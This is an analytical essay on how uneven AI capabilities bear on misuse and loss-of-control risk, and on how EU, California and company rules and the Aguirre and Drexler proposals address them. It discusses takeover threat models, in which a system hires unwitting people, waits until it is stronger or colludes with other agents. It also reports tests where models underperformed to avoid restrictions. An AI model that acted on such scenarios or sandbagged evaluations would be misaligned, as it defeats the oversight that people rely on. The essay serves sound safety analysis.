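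Outcomes less severe than extinction require fewer capabilities. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale, developed by Stix and colleagues, that sorts losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. In a "bounded" loss, a system does great damage but people can stop it fairly easily. Such a system might need only one strong skill and permissions it should not have been given. A "strict" loss is both severe and persistent, and to persist, a system needs money, copies of itself, allies and the ability to recover. Carlsmith's scenario, in which AI systems permanently disempower almost all of humanity, is at the strict end of the scale, but the systems would not have to survive without people, as they would after an extinction.

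People could also lose control without any AI system working against them. They might hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because competitors do the same or because they trust the results, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to intervene. This "passive" loss of control requires a system that is useful across many areas, but it need not be able to deceive anybody. The Generalist might be good enough. Someone could also release a highly autonomous system on purpose. The many-skills argument covers neither case.

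### Whether unevenness makes a system safer

If escaping control takes many skills, a system with large gaps should be less able to do it. Morris, Altman and colleagues expect a highly jagged system to pose a lower risk of autonomous loss of control than a smooth agent. They suggest that it may be a specialist that cannot carry out complex plans across several domains alone. It would still depend on people to fill its gaps, and those people would probably also be monitoring it.

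An opposing worry, called the "Golem Problem" after the clay servant of Jewish legend, is that a system might have superhuman ability in coding or science but lack the common sense to use it safely. Such a system could pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences, or do what a malicious user asked.

These two ideas are compatible because they concern different harms. An agent that writes superb code but has a poor grasp of context might delete the only copy of some medical records when told to cut a company's storage costs. The same agent would be unlikely to hide from a security team for months. A company that relied on the agent's gaps to prevent an escape would still have to guard against the deletion. Morris, Altman and colleagues call for experiments on how jaggedness relates to real risks, and both ideas remain hypotheses until somebody runs them.

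### Maximum, minimum and the cases between

The contrast can be written as a pair of rules. If any one skill is enough to cause a harm, the risk follows a system's maximum score. If the harm requires every skill, the risk follows the minimum. A power mean covers the cases between:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here the scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so a gain in one area fully offsets an equal loss in another. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and gives the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit, and the highest as p rises without limit. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses this family of averages to score progress towards AGI.

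| System | Maximum | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Specialist | 100 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5 |
| The Generalist | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| The Uneven System | 95 | 57.5 | 43.6 | 33.0 | 20 |

The Specialist ranks first when systems are scored by their maximum and last under every other rule. The Uneven System ranks above the Generalist only if p is above about 0.8, so even a modest penalty for weak areas reverses their order. The rules also differ in which improvements raise the score most. Adding five points to each of the Uneven System's strong areas raises its harmonic mean from 33.0 to 33.3, while adding five points to each weak area raises it to 39.6.

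This is only an illustration. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their ratings into a single estimate because nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together. They think the properties are necessary for loss of control but don't know whether having all of them would be sufficient. The scores in the table are also percentiles, which give little indication of how far a system at the top exceeds the people just below it.

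Extreme rules have practical problems too. The minimum changes only when the weakest area improves, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* points out, so it can miss years of progress elsewhere. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage in the AGI Score, so its minimum, geometric mean and harmonic mean are all zero, however good it is at mathematics.

The best rule depends partly on who chooses which skills are tested. A hacker with ten possible ways into a network can pick the one that suits their best skill, so the maximum matters most. People trying to contain an AI system can look for its worst skill and make it rely on that, so the minimum matters more if they find the weakness in time. For example, Go programs strong enough to beat the best professionals had a blind spot that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it.

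### Helpers that fill the gaps

The minimum rule assumes that a system works alone. If tools, hired people and other AI systems raise every score to at least 50, the results change sharply:

| System | Minimum alone | Minimum with helpers | Harmonic mean alone | Harmonic mean with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Specialist | 5 | 50 | 5.5 | 52.6 |
| The Generalist | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| The Uneven System | 20 | 50 | 33.0 | 65.5 |

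The Generalist gains nothing from helpers of average skill. With their help, the Uneven System overtakes the Generalist on the harmonic mean, and the Specialist nearly catches up. Because average help is easy to find and skill at the 95th percentile is scarce, a system with a few great strengths may gain more from helpers than one that is competent at everything.

An economic model shows the same effect for teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses the harmonic mean of a group's skills to measure how productive they are. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a harmonic mean of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. Together they average 5 in each skill, so their harmonic mean is 5, nearly three times either one's alone. The model is about firms and wages, but a group of AI agents with complementary strengths could benefit in the same way.

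By this logic, copies of one model are poor helpers because they share its weaknesses. Ten copies of the coder still average 1 at writing. An agent would need help from different systems, which do not always work well together. Imas and colleagues cite experiments in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because their aims conflicted, they lost context when handing work to each other, and they checked work poorly. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39% to 70%. Loss of control would require a lot of sequential planning. But copies of one model could in principle pass their complete working state to each other, which people can't do, so these difficulties may not last.

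In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that could together have the full range of human abilities even though none of them is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent plans a financial report and passes the work to others that search for news, extract figures from company filings and run the analysis. No agent could produce the report alone. They warn that such a network might form without anybody designing it, and that people might not recognise it at first because tests usually examine one system at a time.

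People can also be part of the patchwork. A freelancer might unknowingly fill a gap in an AI system's abilities by passing an identity check for a customer they believe is human. If a person sets the goals and plans the operation, and the AI system supplies one skill, this is misuse, and the person is in control. If the AI system sets the goals and hires people for small, separate jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Dependence on people is a good safeguard when those people understand the purpose of their work and can refuse it, but a poor one when each sees only a small part of the operation.

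A system that uses human helpers also risks being reported by them. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting a job, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The Generalist needs fewer helpers, so it keeps the advantage of being less likely to be found out.

### Why "human-level at everything" is the wrong bar

Loss of control could become possible before AI matches humans at every task, although people often assume the two would happen together. A missing human skill is reassuring only if the system would need that skill to take control. An AI system doesn't have to appreciate music or feel grief to win a struggle over computers and money, just as it doesn't have to understand war to win a war game. A system could therefore score well below human level on a test of every human ability when it already had the abilities it needed to take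 control.

Carlsmith's threshold requires less breadth but more depth. The system must outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion. It must also make and carry out plans, and understand well enough what it would gain from power over people. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. These figures are rough personal judgements, and they depend on whether people build such systems and fail to align them.

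The choice of tasks can change how safe a system looks. If only four of the ten areas matter, the Uneven System's relevant minimum rises from 20 to 95 when all four are among its strengths, but stays at 20 when even one is a weakness.

Great skill in one area may also make up for weakness in another. When chess programs first beat the world's best players, they probably still judged positions less well than a grandmaster, but they won because they could examine far more moves. An AI agent that is bad at choosing between plans might try a hundred at once. One that can't earn money might steal it, and one that can't do laboratory work might persuade a scientist to do it. The lists of necessary skills are based on how people would do the task, so they may include some that a very different system could do without.

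But substitution has limits. No amount of reasoning will reveal a random password that appears nowhere in the available data. A plan that relies on new physical technology would probably take many rounds of trial and error, because exact calculation is impossible for most complicated materials. Experiments take time and equipment, and running many of them makes it more likely that other people will notice. An agent that can run a hundred plans on a computer may get only one chance at a plan that involves a factory.

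### The case that a system will lack the full set

One optimistic argument pictures AI development as shooting at two targets. A system hits the first if it does not want to take over, and the second if it could. The four combinations of hits and misses have very different results.

| | Unable to take over | Able to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want to** | A flawed but useful tool | A very powerful, friendly system |
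| **Wants to** | A failed attempt that warns people | Catastrophe |

Few of the possible combinations of abilities would let an AI system take over the world. Pessimists often argue that developers are likely to give a system dangerous motives because most possible goals are dangerous. By the same reasoning, developers are likely to miss the combinations of abilities that a takeover requires. Eight billion people have general intelligence, and none of them can conquer the world. Training removes the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its job and leaves many others in place. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories did not stop him from becoming world chess champion, though it would have been a serious handicap in running a government. Similarly, a system trained to write software may be incompetent at much of what a takeover requires.

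If so, the first systems that try to take over will fail. Each failure would lead to better security, more research and stricter rules, which would make the next attempt harder. Optimists expect these improvements to outpace the growth in capability, or expect public alarm to stop the most dangerous kinds of development.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that developers choose at random what to train for. If four areas out of ten are picked at random, the chance that all four are among the Uneven System's five strengths is only 1 in 42. But companies want systems that can plan, negotiate, find security flaws, do research and manage large projects, and these skills overlap heavily with those on the lists above. General-purpose models also tend to improve at many things together, as the common factor in their scores shows. Although a chess program is very unlikely to acquire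 the full set of skills by accident, developers might deliberately build most of them into an agent meant to run a multinational company.

A better version of the argument compares AI systems with one another instead of with people. A triathlete who swims, cycles and runs very well would lose to a relay team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. Similarly, a general agent might be better than any person at every relevant skill and still lose to people who had specialised AI systems protecting their banks, networks and laboratories. The danger then depends on the gap between the rogue system and its opponents, and it grows if one system or group becomes far more capable than the rest. This gives defenders a reason to have strong AI systems too, but those systems will protect them only if they are reliable and don't cooperate with the agent they are supposed to stop.

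Failed attempts may also be rarer than optimists expect, because a system that could judge its own chances would have a reason to wait until it was stronger. But a rival with different goals may overtake it while it waits, and a system that expected this might act early and fail. How many warnings people would get therefore depends on how well the first dangerous systems understand their own position.

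### The order in which skills arrive

AI systems may reach dangerous levels in different skills years apart. Sotala argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that the crucial capabilities could emerge at any point on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which may lead to "very strange outcomes".

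If dangerous knowledge comes before sound judgement, the early harms will mostly be accidents and misuse. A system that can break into a network but can't foresee how people will react may cause serious damage, yet will likely make obvious mistakes in any long plan of its own. People would have a chance to learn from these incidents. The tests of late 2026 fit this order so far, since models beat a hardened network but were only borderline at designing useful evaluations.

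If AI systems develop judgement and planning before dangerous skills, everyday use will be safer, but there will be fewer warnings. Such a system would make few careless errors and might seem trustworthy. When it later gained a dangerous skill, it could immediately use it in a competent plan. Suppose a harmful task needs four skills, and a system scores 95, 95, 95 and 20 on them. Its minimum score of 20 makes it look far from dangerous, but a single round of training that raised the last score to 95 would raise the minimum to 95 as well.

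Some skills matter more if an AI system gains them early, because they give it access to others. A very persuasive system can get people to use their abilities on its behalf. A system skilled at hacking can obtain money and computers, and one skilled at AI research could build a successor without the same gaps. Being bad at bookkeeping would delay a system much less than being bad at persuasion, since it could easily get someone else to keep the books.

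### Rising floors and new spikes as warning signs

Morris, Altman and colleagues want evaluators to track both spikes, meaning sudden gains in one area, and rises in the floor, the level a system reaches almost everywhere. They note that AI companies' safety rules concentrate on spikes in particular dangerous skills, although complex attacks usually combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. They argue that a higher floor makes new dangerous spikes more likely and may show that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. They expect models with a floor at the "Emerging" level to have limited effects even if they are very strong in a few areas, because most uses require at least some memory and planning.

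Tracking only a model's weakest areas would leave people open to surprises. A model could become much better at finding software flaws, and so endanger banks and power grids, while its weakest areas did not improve. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest tracking which spikes in capability are growing fastest, so that defenders can strengthen the systems most at risk before those skills become widely available.

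For a harm that needs one skill and a willing user, a spike gives earlier warning than the floor. For loss of control, the floor is more informative, but only if evaluators measure it over the relevant skills. A floor across all human abilities might stay low just because a model cannot fold laundry. The jaggedness index cannot replace the floor, because it falls when weak areas catch up with strong ones. If the Uneven System raised its five weak areas from 20 to 95, its index would drop from 1.24 to 0, yet it would become the most dangerous of the three systems by the minimum rule.

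Tests can also underestimate a system's floor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored worse on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A false low score matters more under the minimum rule than under any other, because one apparent weakness is enough to make the whole system look safe. Evaluators would need good evidence that the weakness was real. For example, they could run several different tests, or train the model briefly on the skill to see whether its score jumps.

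Groups of systems need their own tests. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that networks of agents can complete, and looking for tasks that a network solves routinely but none of its members can solve alone. They also suggest watching for agents that form stable, closely connected groups. Twenty agents might each have a floor of 20 and still form a network with a floor of 90, if every skill is a strength of at least one agent and the agents can find each other.

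## Laws, company rules and designs based on the distinction

A rule against harms that need one skill would have to be based on depth in that skill, and a rule against loss of control on many skills together. Existing laws mostly work less directly. They use breadth to decide which models to cover, then use compute, the amount of computation used in training, to decide which of those models need extra care. Company safety policies come closer to measuring depth. Some researchers would rather limit how broad the systems themselves are, or what else they can combine with that breadth.

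### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth. Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The word "competently" implies a minimum level of skill, but the Act does not specify that level or how many tasks make a wide range. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible.

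Under the guidelines' simpler test, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The figure of 10²³ is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb shows why:

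training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training data

With a billion parameters, 10²³ operations are enough for about 17 trillion word fragments.

A model can pass this test and still be too narrow to count. The guidelines work through several examples, all trained with 10²⁴ operations:

| What the model does | Passes the simple test | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Handles a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
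| Only transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Only reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Only generates music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Only plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Only models weather or physical systems | No | No |

As an exception, a smaller model also counts if it can do a wide range of tasks. The Specialist would not count, even if its one strong area were breaking into computers. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, might still apply to it, but those depend on what people use a system for.

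According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with great depth. It classes a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

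This standard moves with the leading models, and the Commission confirms that it does not read "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. If the best models' score on some dangerous skill rises from 80 to 95 over a few years, a model that still scores 80 no longer matches them, although it can do as much damage as before unless defences have improved. In practice, the compute figure partly offsets this movement, because the presumption applies until the Commission changes it or accepts a provider's argument against it.

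Providers can contest the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but they have to supply the evidence. Safeguards do not exempt a model, because the class depends on what the model can do. A model that could help someone make a weapon belongs in the class even if it refuses to.

The Commission can also place individual models in the class. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of tasks a model can do without extra training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and its tools. They also include whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the class covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model must qualify as general-purpose to be included, however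 dangerous it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3, a protein model, qualifies.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Amendments that took effect in July delayed the rules for high-risk uses, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), but left the 10²⁵ figure in place.

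### California's SB 53 and the revoked US order

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier model must also be a foundation model, which the law defines by the breadth of its training data, the generality of its output and its adaptability to a wide range of tasks.

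The harms that SB 53 addresses are much more specific. They include a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Whether a developer has duties under the law therefore depends on breadth and compute, but the duties largely concern depth in dangerous areas. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these duties as safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. ZwillGen notes that some apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold based on the company's size rather than the model's ability.

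California law requires companies to disclose their plans, but Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that it sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks and kill switches. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

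An earlier federal rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, set a separate reporting threshold for biological models. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which had to be broad and perform well at tasks that threaten security, the economy or public health. Until officials wrote detailed criteria, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. ESM3 was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, about ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

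The lower figure was a rough way to catch narrow systems that might have a dangerous skill. But it depended on the subject of the data rather than the danger, so a model of crop genes could cross it as easily as a model of viruses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Breadth required | Sign of depth | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Wide range of tasks | "Competently", with no level given | Enforceable |
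| EU, systemic risk | Wide range of tasks | Matches the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Enforceable |
| SB 53 | Wide range of tasks | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| 2023 US order | Wide range, except under the biological threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked |

### Why compute is a poor proxy

Compute is a practical measure for regulators because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

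Training compute does not measure breadth, because the same amount can produce a chess program or a general assistant, as the Commission's examples show. It also does not indicate which areas a model is good at. Two developers might each train a model with 10²⁵ operations, one using a large collection of virology papers and the other using none.

Compute tracks depth best within a single family of models, because each family has its own slope and starting point in the formula that Ruan and colleagues fitted. If one family starts a point higher and a tenfold increase in compute adds one point in both, its model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations will match a rival trained with 3 × 10²⁵, but only the rival will cross the EU's threshold. Better algorithms and data keep producing such differences, so the models that fall below any fixed threshold become more capable each year.

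Developers can also add ability after training. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² operations on each ARC-AGI puzzle. At the upper end, a thousand puzzles would take 10²⁵ operations, as many as the EU's training threshold, but these operations would not count towards it. The European Commission acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or the software around them.

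Compute is more defensible as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. *Recital 111* of the AI Act describes a system of this kind, in which benchmarks supplement the compute threshold and the Commission adjusts it as technology changes. A filter that catches some harmless models creates extra work and paperwork for their developers. Missing a small model with one dangerous skill is more serious, and neither the EU's threshold nor California's would catch such a model. California's legislators recognised part of this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), where they found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further laws.

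### What company frameworks measure

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for depth in named areas. A company tests its new models in each area, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The companies revise these policies often. The 2025 versions covered the following areas:

| Policy | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research |
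| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control |

Many thresholds describe what a model would enable a person to do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. For harms that need a single skill, this kind of threshold is a better fit than a benchmark score.

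As models become broader, a list of risk areas can leave some out, and companies disagree about which ones belong. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Widely used models also cause harm through ordinary mistakes in tax, medicine or engineering, which the frameworks' thresholds are not meant to catch.

Thresholds are even harder to set for combinations of skills. Suppose a company sets an alert threshold of 90 for each of four skills, and its new model rises from 40 to 85 in all of them. The model triggers no alert, although its lowest score has more than doubled. If the risk of losing control of the model depends on the weakest of those skills, the company has missed the most important change.

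The policies do cover some combinations of abilities. AI research requires many abilities, and Anthropic set one of its thresholds at fully automating the work of its entry-level remote researchers. Google DeepMind's category for undermining control combines situational awareness with stealth. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and self-replication as areas for further study. General improvements also tend to raise scores in the named areas, so tests in those areas will often give some warning that a model's minimum level of ability across tasks is rising.

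A short list also lets testers study a few areas closely with the help of specialists. The remedy for its gaps is probably to add a measure of the floor, as Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest, and tests of long tasks that mix several areas. A much longer list would spread the same specialists over more areas without testing any of the combinations.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre wants governments to stop developers from building certain systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, the letters of AGI stand for autonomy, generality (which includes adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to depth). Aguirre argues that danger rises sharply when a system is strong in all three, because that combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them entirely.

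If a system lacks one of the properties, people still have a role. For example, somebody has to act on a passive assistant's answers.

Aguirre proposes tiers of regulation that depend mainly on how many of the properties are strong. Some tiers require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
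|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case that also covers control of the system |
| 4 | Above a cap on compute | Prohibited | Prohibited |

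The cap is 10²⁷ operations for training, or 10²⁰ operations per second while running. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to leave one property out.

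AlphaFold, which is strong only in intelligence, would be in tier 1. So would the Specialist, but giving it the means to act alone would move it to tier 2. The Generalist is broad, but its scores of 55 are well below those of experts. The Uneven System is harder to place because Aguirre requires a general model to match experts across a broad range of tasks, and the Uneven System has expert-level scores in only half of the areas.

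The tiers treat the three properties as equally important, which suits loss of control better than misuse. A narrow system that designs dangerous molecules is strong in only one property, so it could fall in the same tier as a harmless chess program, and the regulator would have to rely on the clause about risk and use. Users can also add autonomy easily, by putting a passive model inside a program that feeds its answers back to it and carries out its instructions. This may turn a tier 2 system into a tier 3 one without any change to the model, so regulators would have to classify a model by what users could easily turn it into.

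Aguirre's proposed alternative, "Tool AI", can still include a general-purpose model of about average human ability alongside narrow systems, provided that people have guaranteed control over the whole. No such guarantees exist for today's general models, which Aguirre describes as unpredictable in their scope, behaviour and results. This part of the proposal therefore depends on engineering that nobody has yet done.

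### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of AI services could supply general abilities without any single agent that has them all. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a text or checking an engineering design, and some services coordinate others.

The collection becomes general because it includes the service of developing new services. If a hospital needs a way to predict demand for beds, the work might go as follows:

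1. One service interprets the request and asks the staff to clarify it.
2. Others suggest possible designs, and people choose among them.
3. Development services build the new tool and test it.
4. The hospital uses the finished tool while other services monitor it and collect feedback.
5. The development services use the feedback to produce a better version.

The bed-prediction tool does not need the ability to build AI systems. Separate services build it, and they do not need to be able to run a hospital. Drexler thinks this separation lets AI speed up AI research without any agent that rewrites itself. The improvement happens across the whole research process, and people can inspect its individual tasks.

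Drexler also separates breadth of knowledge from breadth of action. A very good translation system might draw on psychology, geophysics and chemistry, because the texts it translates mention them. A test of its knowledge would make it look general, even though its only task is to turn one text into another.

Large language models have made this separation look less secure, because the training that gave them broad knowledge also let them do a wide range of tasks. The translation system could stay narrow only if its developers made it unable to do other tasks or made it refuse them, and a model that contains chemistry knowledge may still answer chemistry questions if a user finds the right prompt.

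Drexler's proposal is partly a forecast that companies would have little reason to build risky self-transforming agents, because open collections of services would provide the same value more easily. Leading developers have instead put much effort into general-purpose agents. This counts against the forecast about incentives, but it does not show that the design would fail if governments or customers insisted on it.

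Drexler does not claim that the design is safe in itself. A rich set of services could empower bad actors, produce addictive products and make it easier to build dangerous agents. Drexler says further study is needed on how to prevent a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

### The case for deep, narrow tools

Many of the benefits people want from AI need depth more than breadth. AlphaFold predicts protein structures for biologists, though it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. A tool that reads X-rays has a clear job, so its makers can collect thousands of typical cases, measure how often it is wrong and tell doctors when not to use it. Nobody could do the same for every request a general assistant might receive.

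Narrowness also limits what can go wrong. A system that only reads X-rays lacks nearly all the skills it would need to escape control, and anyone who stole it could use it only to read X-rays. This protection is much weaker for narrow tools in dangerous subjects, where the one skill may be what a thief wants.

A forum essay, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, makes the stronger prediction that, with equal data and computing power, a thousand specialised networks would outperform one general system at any real business or military objective. It argues that a general system is larger and slower, needs more checks and has abilities that most jobs don't require.

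Freezing a narrow system's parameters after training helps prevent it from taking over only if developers also restrict its record of what it has done and the tools it can use. The essay claims that freezing is enough, because a frozen network forms no new memories and so can't keep track of which steps of a plan it has completed. This argument fails for a system that can keep notes. Agents built on frozen models already complete software tasks that take people many hours, because the surrounding program gives them a record of what they have done.

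### Whether general systems are cheaper and better

General models have overtaken specialised ones in language and competition mathematics, but not in weather forecasting or protein structure prediction. The forum essay's bet therefore looks wrong for much office work but reasonable for some sciences.

Whether a narrow model saves money depends on how often people will use it. Suppose a narrow translation model costs $2 million to build and saves one cent per request compared with a general model that already exists. It pays for itself after 200 million requests. A large online shop might make that many requests, but a town council that needs occasional help with planning law never will. Companies therefore have reason to build specialists for a few very common tasks and use a general model for everything else.

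Supporters of narrow tools can reasonably reply that prices depend partly on law. If the general model's developer had to pay for all the harm the model caused, its requests would cost more. An extra cent of liability per request would double the saving in the example and halve the number of requests needed, to 100 million. Aguirre's plan for strict liability works this way, though it would have less effect where the people harmed can't trace the harm to a particular model.

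Developers might also extract narrow models from a general one, although how well this works for large models remains uncertain. This would make specialists cheaper and leave fewer people with access to a broad system, but somebody would still have to build and guard the general model.

### Joining narrow systems together

People can combine narrow models into a broad system, so limiting the breadth of each model does not limit the breadth of the system. If a provider bundled ten specialist models, none would count as general-purpose under the EU's definition or bring the duties that providers of such models have, although a model that coordinated the ten might be broad enough to qualify.

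For Drexler, the purpose of the design is to produce general ability by combining services. The connections between services matter, in his view, because they give people places to intervene. An engineer can decide which services may exchange messages, how much memory and computing power each gets, and whether one can change another. A service that proposes designs can send them to a competing service that looks for faults. Drexler argues that collusion between such systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, for instance by using systems with different histories and information.

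These safeguards take time. If a person approves every exchange between services, a rival who removes the approvals will finish sooner. Drexler replies that speed matters less for strategic decisions than for tactical ones, and that people can evaluate advice before they act on it. This is plausible for a plan to build a power station, but less so for stopping a cyberattack, where the defenders may have only minutes.

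Regulators could judge the assembled system as well as its parts. The same ten services might be acceptable when a person sets each task but need much stricter control when a coordinating program pursues its own goals for weeks. In Aguirre's terms, joining the services makes the system general, and the coordinating program may make it autonomous.

### Goals that are easy to measure

People might lose influence over the future even if no AI system tried to take over. Trial and error works well for goals with quick, countable results, such as sales or clicks, and badly for goals such as a well-informed public. If AI helps much more with the first kind of goal, organisations that pursue it will outcompete the rest and control a growing share of resources.

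This could happen while people become richer. Suppose the world's resources grow tenfold, but the share that people direct falls from 100% to 20%. People then direct twice as much as before, while automated systems direct four times as much as people.

Sceptics doubt that competition rewards measurable goals so strongly. They argue that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and that politicians often ignore economists' advice on raising GDP, even though GDP is easy to measure. Those who hold the worry reply that long-term profit and survival can also be measured, and that companies are good at linking short-term figures to them. This reply is more convincing for companies than for governments, whose success depends on many things besides a published figure.

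Powerful narrow tools could also help people steer. Machines became stronger than people long ago, and people used the extra power for their own purposes. But an engine can serve almost any goal, while automated reasoning may serve some goals much better than others. If so, more automated reasoning would change the direction of the world as well as its speed.

A further objection is that a system with a detailed understanding of the world would not have to rely on trial and error. Developers could teach it to reason on short tasks with clear results and then give it long, complicated ones, much as an employer explains a new job to a capable adult. But the developers would still be choosing the system by trial and error, because they can't see what it is aiming for. A system that learned to raise a score over 100 days might plan equally well over 10,000 days and still be trying to raise the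 score. Understanding what people want does not guarantee that a system will pursue it. Whether training on measurable goals leads a system to pursue the goals people really have is an open empirical question. If it does, much of the worry would go away.

People could also keep studying the problem and replace bad systems with better ones, if they have enough time. If AI makes the world change very quickly, serious investment in the problem might begin only five or ten years before the most important decisions, and by then people might no longer be able to judge whether the systems around them were working well.

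The worry does not apply equally to all narrow systems. A news feed that selects posts for immediate clicks may make politics more bitter, but it does not choose posts to produce that result. A company that tested changes to its feed on more and more users over longer and longer periods, and kept whatever raised a chosen measure, would come closer to steering society. AlphaFold does not do this, but a narrow system that targets political advertising might, and a rule based only on breadth would allow it. Limits on how independently such a system acts, and on how far ahead it optimises, would address the problem more directly.
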